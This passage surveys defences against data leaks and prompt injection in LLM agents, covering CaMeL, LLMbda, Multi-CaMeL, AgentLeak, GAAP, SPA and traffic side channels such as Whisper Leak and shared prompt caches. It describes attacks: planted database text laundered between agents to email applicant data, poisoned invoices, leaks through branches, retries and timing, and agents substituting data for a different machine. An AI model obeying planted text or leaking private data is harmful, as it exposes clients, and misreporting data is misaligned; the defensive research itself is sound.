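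Attack rates without policies are low because, in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain. The fixed plan defeats those attacks without any label checks, so AgentDojo's overall security score is a poor test of CaMeL's data tracking. The other 47 combinations are a better test, because in those the plan could plausibly do what the attacker wants.

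People also have to write and maintain the policies. In a passage that Willison quotes, the CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden and the risk of user fatigue, where people get so many approval requests that they start accepting them all. A tired caseworker could then approve the address that the interpreter had blocked.

### Branches, errors and timing

As in FIDES, the choice of calls can reveal a secret even when every call passes its check. If the benefits assistant opens a charity's public web page only for clients at a protected address, anyone who can link the request to a client learns that the client is in hiding.

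The CaMeL paper acknowledges this kind of leak. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), the CaMeL paper analyses conditional requests to outside servers, errors that change which visible actions follow, and a timing example in which the program can read a clock. An error leaks information when it occurs only for certain secret values and stops the program before a step that outsiders can see.

CaMeL offers a strict mode for the leaks through branches and errors, which adds a condition's tags to whatever depends on that condition. The request for the charity's page would then carry the restriction on the client's protected status, and the policy could block it. However, strict mode would also restrict harmless steps in the same branch, such as looking up the town hall's opening hours.

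Loops can leak in the same way. If an assistant sends one request for each child in a client's household, the number of requests reveals the number of children. Tallam and Miller suggest that CaMeL automatically switch to strict mode for such loops, limit the number of repetitions, or combine the requests into one.

CaMeL's interpreter gives programs no access to a clock, so they can't measure time, but an outside observer can still time their requests as they arrive.

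### Conversations as programs in LLMbda

The CaMeL paper does not prove that the system's tracking is sound, and it calls formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues built a system with such a proof, LLMbda, which they released in February 2026 and revised in July. LLMbda is a lambda calculus, a minimal programming language made of functions, extended to include conversations with a language model. It represents these conversations as lists of messages.

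A program in LLMbda can send a message, receive a reply, fork the conversation or clear it. Forking makes a temporary copy for a side task and discards the copy afterwards. If the model replies with code, the program can run it. These operations are enough to build the dual-model pattern. To put a question to a quarantined model, the program forks the conversation, clears the copy and asks the question there. It keeps only the answer, so the landlord's email never enters the main conversation.

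LLMbda gives every value a label, and each conversation's label is the join of the labels of all the messages sent in it. It also labels the program's current position according to the data that led the program there. If a model writes code after reading an untrusted email, that code runs with an untrusted label, and everything it computes is labeled untrusted too.

The main theorem is a form of noninterference for programs that involve chance and may fail to finish. Let μ(x) be the probability that an observer sees outcome x when the secret is s, and ν(x) the probability when it is s′. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because a program may run forever or stop when it violates a policy. The theorem guarantees a single set of numbers ω(x) such that

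μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every x, with Σω(x) ≤ 1.

Any difference between the two cases must come from runs that don't finish. The office has two standard letters, an ordinary one and a special one that goes only to landlords of clients at a protected address. If μ gives the ordinary letter probability 1 and ν gives the special letter probability 1, then ω would have to add up to at least 2, which the theorem rules out.

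Now suppose the program sends the ordinary letter for most clients but stops without sending anything for a client at a protected address. Then μ(letter) = 1 and ν(letter) = 0, and ω = μ satisfies the condition. The theorem permits this program, although a landlord who expects a letter could learn the secret from its absence. If the program finishes in both cases, μ and ν must be equal. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing:

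½ Σ|μ(x) − ν(x)| ≤ ½(1 − Σμ(x)) + ½(1 − Σν(x)).

In this example both sides equal ½, so the program leaks as much as the bound allows.

To find ω, Garby and colleagues define an altered run of the program that replaces any computation with a dummy value as soon as its label becomes secret. The altered run gives the same results for both secrets and finishes at least as often as the real one. They checked the proof in Lean, and it covers both the interpreter that actually calls the language model and the code that the model writes while the program runs.

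### Exceptions that a reviewer can see

LLMbda lets a program endorse an untrusted value, but only through an explicit command. Another theorem shows that endorsing data this way can't weaken the protection of secrets. Code that runs with an untrusted label can't use the command to remove that label, so an email stays untrusted even if its text leads a model to write an endorsement.

Garby and colleagues contrast this with FIDES, which doesn't track secrets through the choice of steps and can let answers from a short fixed list pass a policy. They accept that each relaxation is defensible, but object that a reviewer looking at one run can't tell whether an accepted value was an intended exception or a leak. They also note that FIDES's theorem covers one particular agent loop, while theirs covers every program in the language.

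Even a short answer can have large consequences. Zhou and Zhang describe a source that may answer only yes or no when asked whether a draft is approved for release. That one bit decides whether confidential data leaves the organisation, so a limit on the size of an answer can't replace a rule about who may give it.

To test LLMbda, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori and gave it the same banking tasks. It completed 75% with GPT-5.2 and 64.6% with MiMo-v2.5, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with policies on. Randori did better partly because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets the planner endorse data. Without endorsement, it completed 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5.

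Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, and both used a file that the user had told the agent to follow when making a payment. The attacker replaced the file's contents with a false request, which the agent's plan endorsed. Without endorsement, the agent blocked the attack.

### Two flows that CaMeL misses

If a program sends an email only when an account balance is above some threshold, CaMeL blocks the program, because the balance's tags apply inside the branch. But a program can store the result of the comparison in a variable and send the email later. CaMeL raises the variable's label only if the program writes to the variable. As in Denning's example with two flags, the variable can end up equal to the secret because the program skipped a write. Its label is still public, so a later email that depends on it passes the check.

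LLMbda prevents the equivalent leak by stopping a program that tries to change a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. Whether the program stops can still reveal one bit, which the theorem allows.

The other leak that Garby and colleagues describe lies outside CaMeL's interpreter. When a plan fails, an ordinary Python loop around the interpreter starts another attempt without the earlier labels. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt, so the outcome can reveal one bit about the secret. The loop can carry that bit into the next attempt, which can reveal another.

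These bits add up, like the repeated yes-or-no answers in FIDES. Sixteen attempts would be enough to identify a client's date of birth, since sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and a hundred years contain about 36,500 dates. The CaMeL paper acknowledges the problem, and the system censors the error messages that pass between attempts, but the paper offers no formal guarantee that this is enough.

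Randori avoids such a loop by practising on invented data, which contains no secrets, so it can fail and retry freely. It then writes a final plan that runs on the real data without retries. The one-bit allowance still applies to each run, so a script that kept restarting the whole agent on the same client's file could reopen the leak.

The only reply from a CaMeL author is *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which Ilia Shumailov co-wrote with Peters-Gill and others. They accept the criticism about skipped writes. Their system has the same flaw because it extends CaMeL's interpreter, and they leave the repair to future work. Their system doesn't retry failed plans, so the leak through repeated attempts doesn't arise in it.

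Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into text could make the value trusted. The reply doesn't address this fault.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't survive when several CaMeL agents work together. In their test, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it and told a third agent to send the summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated the instruction as data, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user, and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

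Each agent had followed its own plan correctly. The planted text became trusted only when it passed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that in any hierarchy of agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can pass results to one another freely, some user request will let that data change the system's plan.

Multi-CaMeL splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. For example, the coordinator would write "Send the attached summary to Julie" as the instruction and pass the summary as a variable. The receiving agent's privileged model sees the instruction and the variable's name but not its contents. The interpreter keeps each variable's tags when the variable moves between agents, and it rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. If the interpreter misses a dependency, untrusted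 text could get into an instruction.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Each model faced 949 attacks in each arrangement. On average, 12.9% succeeded against ordinary agents, 0.2% against separate CaMeL agents and none against multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. Two older models account for most of the successful attacks on ordinary agents, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, so these attacks are a weak test of current models.

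The tests also ran without data policies. They show that planted text did not add actions, but not whether multi-CaMeL would keep a client's address from a recipient who wasn't allowed to see it. The design carries the tags that such a policy would need.

On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using separate CaMeL agents lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. In some cases, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or period returned data for a similar one, and the coordinator's plan continued despite the mismatch.

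### Channels outside a proof's model

Garby and colleagues' theorem treats the language model as a function that answers prompts, but a prompt often travels to another company's servers. If the benefits assistant sends a client's file to a hosted model for a summary, the provider receives the file, yet the theorem still holds because the provider isn't one of its observers. The theorem also places all tools and data sources inside the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation, so it can't show that a real email service or client database follows the same rules as its simulated counterpart.

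*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows how the choice of observer can change whether an agent counts as secure. The paper compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can't learn anything from it that they couldn't learn from the reference agent. This definition allows disclosures the user intended, such as sending free times to anyone who asks for a meeting.

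In one of his examples, a user approves the exact text of a reply, and each approval allows one message. A planted instruction makes the agent try to send a secret first. The check lets this message through only if the secret is identical to the approved reply. Either way, the attacker receives one message containing the approved text, but it arrives a step earlier if the two are identical.

Dongol proves that the agent is secure against an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages, but insecure against one who also sees when each step happens. If the benefits office used such an agent, it could use the first proof to support a claim that the content of outgoing messages is protected within Dongol's model, but it would still have to list their timing as an unguarded path.

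## Messages between agents and stored memory in the AgentLeak benchmark

Most privacy tests of AI agents examine only the final answer. When several agents share a task, they also send one another messages and write to a shared memory, and private data can pass through both without appearing in the answer. Multi-CaMeL keeps its tags on data that moves between agents, but common multi-agent toolkits don't check these messages for private data by default. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much private data travels this way. In one healthcare workflow they audited, a scheduling agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation after sending the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent.

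### What AgentLeak counts as a leak

AgentLeak, released in February 2026, lists seven paths: the final output, messages between agents, tool arguments, tool results, shared memory, logs and generated files. Each scenario has a task and a private vault, a list of sensitive fields with a median length of 29. The allowed set contains the fields the task needs, typically three. Two specialists rated each field, and a field was allowed only if both thought the task probably or definitely required it.

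Write V for the vault, A for the allowed set and sim(v, c) for how closely text c matches field v in meaning. A run leaks if

sim(v, c) > 0.72 for some field v that is in V but not in A, where c is the text on one of the paths.

Suppose the benefits assistant has to tell a landlord that a client's rent qualifies for a supplement. The allowed set is the client's name and rent. If a coordinating agent passes the whole client file to a letter-writing agent, the run counts as a leak, even if the letter mentions only the name and rent.

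AgentLeak detects leaks in three ways. It searches for canaries, which are harmless markers planted in the data, and for known formats, such as social security numbers. It also uses a language model to judge whether the text reveals a field in other words, for instance by mentioning diabetes treatment instead of a diagnosis code. On 1,000 test passages, the two searches together found 18% of the leaks, and adding the language model raised this to 93%. An expert reviewed 100 detected leaks and agreed that 94 were leaks.

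The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, divided equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and half include an attack. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran each scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. This produced 4,979 usable traces, or records of runs. The models all date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The study measured only final output, messages and shared memory at full scale. It sampled tool arguments and logs in 100 scenarios per model, and covered tool results and generated files only in a demonstration.

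### The arithmetic behind the headline

| Path | Leaks with one agent | Leaks with two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of the three | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Less data leaked in the final output with two agents than with one, though El Yagoubi and colleagues note that the more structured instructions in the two-agent setup may explain part of the difference. Total exposure still rose because the second agent added two paths through which data could leak.

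The paper's headline is that audits of the output alone "miss 41.7% of violations". That percentage is a share of all traces, including those with no violation:

- traces that leaked on any of the three paths: 68.9% of 4,979 ≈ 3,430
- traces that leaked in the final output: 27.2% of 4,979 ≈ 1,354
- traces that leaked only internally: 3,430 − 1,354 = 2,076, or 41.7% of 4,979
- share of leaking traces that an output audit misses: 2,076 ÷ 3,430 ≈ 60%

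The headline therefore understates the finding. Auditing the messages also looks like an easy improvement. Almost every leaking trace leaked in a message, so an auditor who read only the messages would have flagged nearly all of those traces, though perhaps not every leaked field.

The share that an output audit misses varies by model:

| Model | Leaked in the output | Leaked only internally | Share of leaking traces missed |
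|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 24.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 59.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 41.3% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 48.7% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 34.2% | 45% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked the least on every measure, but an audit of outputs alone would have missed a larger share of its leaks than of any other model's. Such an audit can be less informative when a model has learned to avoid leaking information in its answers.

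Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with a strong one, so attacks do not explain the high rates. In a smaller attack-free test, four toolkits leaked in 28% to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap between this and their overall rate of 68.8% to attacks, but the 69.3% rate without attacks contradicts that. The rate evidently depends on the tasks and setup, so 68.8% is a poor forecast for any other system. The finding that messages leaked more often than outputs is more reliable, because it held for all five models and all four fields.

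### Whether a message between trusted agents is a leak

If two agents run in the same program for the same user, a message between them reveals nothing to outsiders, so some readers will not count it as a violation. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish between sharing more data than a task needs, which violates a policy, and exposing data to someone unauthorised, which is a breach. They say they measure policy violations and the conditions that make breaches more likely.

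AgentLeak bases its argument on data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should use and share only the personal data a purpose requires. European, US health and Quebec privacy law all contain versions of this principle, which also applies to sharing inside an organisation. Sharing less also has a practical benefit, because every extra copy of the data can end up in a log, remain in memory or reach an agent that an attacker controls. For example, an agent writing a letter can't include a doctor's note it never received.

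This supports limits on internal sharing, but it doesn't justify counting every such message as a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues say that the allowed fields can differ by path, but their formula uses a single set, and elsewhere they treat all vault data as unauthorised in internal messages. Under that last definition, sending an agent that assesses disability claims the medical evidence it needs would count as a leak.

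It also matters who runs the receiving agent and who can read its records. The benefits office could reasonably treat two agents on its own server as one component if it protected their memory and logs as carefully as its client files. If a contractor ran the letter-writing agent, the same message would be a disclosure to an outside party. El Yagoubi and colleagues leave that decision to each organisation.

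### Defences that check only the output

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested existing defences on a separate set of attack-free scenarios, chosen to encourage disclosure.

| Defence | Leaks in the final output | Leaks in messages or memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Separate roles for agents | 22% | 28% |
| Privacy instructions in the prompt | 19% | 29% |
| PromptGuard, an injection detector | 8% | 29% |
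| Llama Guard | 6% | 30% |
| Output sanitiser | 1% | 31% |

The sanitiser removed nearly all leaks from the output and none from the internal paths, because it reads only the output.

The researchers then built an interceptor that applied the same kind of redaction to messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the lost tasks legitimately required agents to share data, which supports the objection that AgentLeak counts some necessary sharing as leakage. In another 50 scenarios, a ban on all sharing of sensitive data between agents cut completion to between 35% and 65%. A useful interceptor therefore has to redact data according to which fields each agent needs.

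### Private data in reasoning traces

Private data can also build up inside a single agent. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The user may not see the trace, but a log can store it and some services carry it into the next turn.

Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, tested whether open models follow privacy instructions in their reasoning traces. The models acted as personal assistants and had to decide whether to share information such as the user's age for tasks like booking a restaurant. The researchers told them to use placeholders for private data while reasoning. The eight reasoning models still used private data in 19% to 78% of their traces. DeepSeek-R1 used placeholders most often, in about 5% of its traces.

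In most of the leaks that the researchers examined by hand, the model had written down the item it was asked about. When the researchers made three models reason for longer, the models' answers became about 10 percentage points more private, but the share of reasoning traces containing private data rose by about 12 points.

On average, 5.55% of answers included part of the model's reasoning trace. In 24.7% of cases, a prompt injection aimed at the trace revealed at least one private item that a similar attack on the instructions did not. Replacing private data with placeholders before the model answered made answers about 3 points more private, but the share of appropriate information that the models provided fell by 8 points.

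In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) later found the same problem in newer models. The tests gave open models invented records of three people and a rule against revealing anyone's data to another person, in settings that included a hospital portal and a municipal social service. All four model families that can reason before answering sometimes included protected data in their reasoning but not in the answer. This happened in 3% to 49% of replies, depending on the model. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference for any model. The tests used no filters or access controls outside the model.

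Even a refusal could reveal information. When a user asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, the model Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those without one. This is an implicit flow, like the benefits office's choice between two letters. Traces can also act as memory. In one test, Otroshi Shahreza removed a person's record after the first turn but left the earlier reasoning in the conversation. Olmo 3 7B Think then repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations.

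The share of leaking cases that an output audit misses by ignoring reasoning traces depends on how often the answers also leak. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examined 4,000 pairs of traces and answers from agents that combine information from several tools. Of the 3,697 pairs that leaked, 440 leaked only in the trace. An output audit would have missed only those 12%, because the answers leaked in the other 3,257 pairs.

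Training can help keep private data out of reasoning traces. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six small models to follow instructions about the format, style and type of their reasoning, without using any privacy examples. They also used separate sets of trained adjustments for reasoning and answering. Privacy scores rose by about 22 points on average on two benchmarks, though answers sometimes became less useful. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026) found that stronger models benefit more from privacy prompts, while weaker ones need training. None of these methods guarantees that a trace contains no private data, so keeping the data away from the model is a firmer protection.

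### A history of disclosures in GAAP

Suppose the benefits assistant gives a client's address to a housing association on Monday. On Friday, in a separate task, it fetches the tenancy record from the association and prepares to email it to a contractor. A system that starts each task with fresh labels would have no label showing that the record may contain the address.

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with GAAP, software that controls a personal assistant's tool calls. GAAP stores each private item under a name, such as "client 12's address", and the model plans with only the name, as with FIDES's variables. When the plan runs, GAAP supplies the value and attaches the name to it as a label.

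A second database records which outside parties may receive which items. If a call would disclose an item to a party and the database has no decision on that disclosure, GAAP prompts the user for one. It saves the answer for later tasks, unless the user allows the disclosure just once.

GAAP also logs every disclosure it makes. When an outside party returns data, GAAP labels the data with every item the party has received and might send back. On Friday, the tenancy record would therefore carry the address label, and GAAP would check whether the contractor may receive the address. Without the log, GAAP could still show a prompt about sharing the record, but the caseworker would have to realise that it might contain the address.

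To keep these labels from spreading too far, an annotation for each tool states who receives the data and which inputs the tool can return. For example, an airline's website might return a passport number but never a password. If a tool has no annotation, GAAP assumes that it could return everything.

GAAP also tracks branches, much as Denning proposed. When a branch depends on private data, GAAP labels every step on both paths until the paths rejoin. If GAAP blocks a call, the plan continues with a labelled error, so an outsider can't learn a secret from whether the plan stopped.

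The company that runs the model also counts as an outside party. The model may read a result and write a further plan only after the user allows it to receive the private items involved. Every call in the new plan then carries those items' labels. A reasoning trace can therefore contain a stored address only if the user has approved sending that address to the model.

These guarantees depend on correct annotations, on users keeping private data out of their requests, and on sensible permissions. If a caseworker let the housing association receive an address for one purpose and saved that decision, GAAP would allow the same disclosure for another purpose. The log covers only disclosures made through GAAP, so it would not show that the association had passed the address to a landlord. GAAP also doesn't protect integrity, so planted text could still make the assistant order the wrong item.

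Stanley and colleagues tested seven attacks on 20 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None succeeded against GAAP, but each succeeded on at least one task against an unprotected agent. Two defences that rely on a language model to judge calls or write policies each failed against five of the attacks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to change course, GAAP completed about 10% fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. The researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the 10% figure doesn't include tasks that a refusal would have stopped.

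Across AgentDyn and AgentDojo, GAAP cost 2.9 times as much as the unprotected agent and took 188 seconds per task instead of 28. Saving permissions reduced questions to the user from 3.8 to 1.5 per task over 100 tasks. But 80 of those tasks were variations on the other 20, and more varied work would probably require more questions.

### Labels that stay with stored results in SPA

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, track integrity as well as confidentiality across requests. In their example, an attacker puts their own bank account number on an invoice. An agent reads the invoice on Monday and saves the details, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. The attack doesn't need a planted instruction, because the agent will send the money to the attacker if it uses the stored account number.

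SPA handles each request in four stages:

1. **Plan.** As in CaMeL, a model writes the whole plan first. It sees the request and descriptions of earlier results, but not their contents.
2. **Check.** A program follows the confidentiality and integrity labels through every step and branch. If a tool call would break the tool's policy, SPA rejects the whole plan.
3. **Run.** An interpreter carries out the approved plan without changing it. When the plan retrieves an earlier result, the result's original label comes back with it.
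4. **Store.** SPA saves each new result, its label and a description separately.

On Tuesday, the planning model can see that an invoice exists and include it in the plan. But the account number is still untrusted, so the check rejects the payment before any money moves. SPA doesn't send the rejection back to the model for another attempt, which avoids the kind of leak through retries that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL.

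A genuine invoice from outside would also be untrusted, and SPA has no endorsement step to approve it. This strictness makes many ordinary tasks impossible. Girrens and Wang measured the cost on AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, their version that splits each task into several requests. These are the results with the flow check off and on:

| Benchmark | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
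|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.0% off, 29.0% on | 0.4% off, 0.0% on |
| AgentDojo-MQ | 62.5% off, 35.3% on | 0.3% off, 0.2% on |

The attack rates are little evidence of the check's value, because only 0.6% of attacks succeeded without it, even when the planning model could read stored results directly. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark's attack is a weak test of planted data that takes effect later. The case for SPA's security therefore rests mainly on its design. The loss of completed tasks is well measured, at least for GPT-5.4 nano, the small model they used.

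Hiding stored contents from the planning model reduced completion much less. With the flow check off, completion on AgentDojo-MQ was 62.5% when the contents were hidden and 65.9% when the model could read them. When a later request needed a result stored by an earlier one, its plan retrieved that result 95.4% of the time with the flow check off and 89.9% with it on.

SPA relies on the organisation to set correct labels and tool policies, and it treats the user's request as trusted. Both SPA and GAAP follow data through one agent's plan. To cover the messages AgentLeak measured, a developer would have to treat a second agent as a tool, with its own rules about what it may receive.

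SPA also leaves open a path that GAAP guards. SPA's quarantined model reads outside text and stored results, and SPA doesn't limit how confidential that input can be. If another company hosts the model, a client's file can reach that company without a check.

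## Packet sizes and response times in the Whisper Leak study

GAAP and SPA track the content of data as it moves through an agent's plan. An observer who can't read that data may still learn something from its size and timing. In November 2025, two Microsoft researchers showed that someone watching encrypted traffic to an AI chatbot can often tell whether a conversation is about a chosen topic. Response times can also reveal what an AI company's other customers have sent, because its servers may answer faster when they have recently processed the same text.

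### What encryption leaves visible

Chatbots normally communicate with their users over TLS, the encryption behind secure websites. TLS hides what a message says but not how long it is. With the usual ciphers,

size of encrypted message = size of original message + C,

where C is a small constant. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and many services send each token as soon as the model produces it. Anyone who can record the traffic, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, therefore sees a series of sizes and arrival times that follows the answer almost word by word.

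Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used packet sizes to work out the length of each token. Many different texts can fit the same lengths. For example, "She has a … and a …" has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions that use a four-letter noun and then a five-letter noun. The researchers trained a language model to reconstruct text from the lengths, using each reconstructed sentence as context for the next. They also trained it on sample answers from the target assistant, because assistants tend to repeat stock phrases. The model accurately reconstructed 29% of answers and inferred the topic of 55%. Services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, among others, exposed token lengths at the time.

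### The Whisper Leak experiment

Sending several tokens together hides their individual lengths. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) studied whether the overall pattern of packet sizes and timing still reveals what a user asked about. They assume an observer who can record traffic but can't decrypt or change it, and who wants to identify conversations on one sensitive topic.

The researchers prepared 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models. To represent ordinary traffic, they sent 11,716 unrelated Quora questions once each. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so a classifier had to recognise wording it had not seen in training.

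Whisper Leak trained three kinds of classifier on packet sizes, timings or both. The first, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees. The second, an LSTM, is a neural network that reads a sequence in order. The third was a version of the language model BERT, adapted to read sizes and timings as if they were words.

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are really on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. McDonald and Bar Or scored each classifier by its average precision across all levels of recall, where 100% is perfect and guessing gives about 50%. The best classifier scored at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models and above 97% on 17. The paper's text gives 17 as the number above 98%, which doesn't match its table. The lowest score was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's Nova models. Packet sizes usually revealed more about the topic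 than response times did.

### False alarms when the topic is rare

Almost half the conversations in the data were about money laundering, but an internet provider would see very few. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a ratio of 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% even when the classifier caught a fifth of the on-topic conversations. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's announcement of the study, describes this as "no false alarms" but adds that the figures are projections limited by the test data.

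Suppose an observer records N ordinary conversations and n on the topic. If the classifier has recall r and wrongly flags a share f of the ordinary conversations, then

precision = rn ÷ (rn + fN).

With a million ordinary conversations and 100 on the topic, the projected precision for OpenAI's o1-mini falls to 10.5% when the classifier catches half of the on-topic conversations. The observer would get 50 correct flags and about 426 false alarms, even though the classifier misjudges only about one ordinary conversation in 2,300.

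The study could barely measure an error rate that low. A single false alarm in a test with about 2,340 ordinary questions, a fifth of those the researchers collected, would produce a precision of 10.5%. If the test was about that size, the projections of 100% would mean only that the classifier made no false alarms in it. By a standard rule of thumb, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 2,340, or about 0.13%. In the example, that rate would produce 1,280 false alarms alongside 20 correct flags, a precision of 1.5%.

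The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that traffic patterns differ by topic, but weak evidence that an observer could find rare conversations without false alarms. An observer could reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious conversations from the same person. McDonald and Bar Or found that, for the one model they studied at greater length, more training data made the classifiers more accurate.

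### Padding, batching and injected packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three mitigations. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

| Mitigation | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding: add text of random length to each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Batching: send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text waits until the batch is full |
| Injection: add dummy packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic, but no added delay |

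GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect. For most of the other models in the batching test, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk. Batching was less reliable in practice. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, yet they were among the 17 models for which the attack's projected precision was 100%. Two of Google's Gemini 1.5 models sent about 55 tokens at a time, and the attack's precision against them never exceeded 0.4%.

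Padding hides the size of each token but not when it arrives, and batching still reveals roughly how long the answer is. Sending packets of equal size at a fixed rate would hide more, but it would use much more bandwidth and add considerable delay. Even then, the number of packets would reveal the answer's length unless the service made every answer equally long.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft chose padding, and Mistral added something similar. The internet company Cloudflare had already adopted padding after the 2024 study. All the main results predate these changes.

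Microsoft says its padding reduces the attack to a level that is no longer a practical risk. The average score is a poor guide to whether this is true, even though its measured drop of about five points looks too small to support the claim. When a topic is rare, a few extra false alarms per thousand conversations would make the flags nearly useless. A projection of precision with padding switched on would be a better test.

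A provider's padding may also fail to protect applications built on its models. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of deploying such applications and found full defences in only one. On medical and legal test data, their classifiers identified the topic about 90% of the time. Their full system recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation, though the observer needed access to the same application to collect examples. If the benefits office ran its own web page for the assistant, the office itself would have to protect the traffic between that page and its caseworkers.

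### Traffic from agents

An agent calls its model repeatedly, so its traffic also reflects the steps of its task. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of runs in which teams of agents worked on ten kinds of task, including clinical reasoning and contract analysis. A classifier given only packet sizes, directions and times identified the kind of task correctly in about 85% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing.

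The classifier was still 54% to 59% accurate without any size information, so padding alone would not hide what the agents were doing. With traffic from just one agent, it was 66.5% accurate when the agents contacted one another directly and 78% accurate when they worked through a central planner. These rates probably overstate what an observer could achieve outside the laboratory. The classifier only had to choose among ten known tasks, and every agent used the same small model on a local server. When the researchers trained it on one arrangement of agents and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to 52%.

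An observer can also identify the agent itself from its traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a system, AgentPrint, that does this with an F1 score of 0.866 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Organisations can use the same signals to oversee their own agents. *ANT* (2026) provides a dataset for checking agents' behaviour, including risky behaviour, without reading their messages.

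### Shared prompt caches

Before a model writes an answer, it processes the prompt into intermediate results called keys and values, which a server can store in a key-value cache. If a later prompt starts with the same text, the server reuses the stored results for that part and the first token arrives sooner. When customers share a cache, a fast response can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text.

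Suppose the benefits office sends a long letter that begins with a client's name and address. Another customer could send a guess at the opening and learn from the response time whether it matched exactly. The attacker can only confirm guesses, not read the letter, but guessing is easier when the office uses a standard template with only a few blanks.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. For one set of timings, one user sent a prompt, then a second user sent another whose first 95% was identical. For the other set, the prompt was entirely new. Without a shared cache, both sets should follow the same distribution.

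The researchers compared 250 timings of each kind with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(t) be the share of responses that have arrived by time t. The test measures the largest lead of the possible cache hits over the new prompts:

D = max [F_hit(t) − F_new(t)] over all t.

If 80% of the possible hits but only 10% of the new prompts have produced a response after 0.4 seconds, D is at least 0.7. The researchers reported caching only if a D as large as the one they measured would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings of each kind, a D of just under 0.3 meets that threshold.

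Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of them unrelated customers shared a cache. One of the seven was OpenAI, where the sharing involved a text embedding model. At least five providers made changes after the researchers notified them, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. The researchers could not extract unknown prompts token by token, because a single wrong token breaks the match and each test adds the tester's own guess to the cache.

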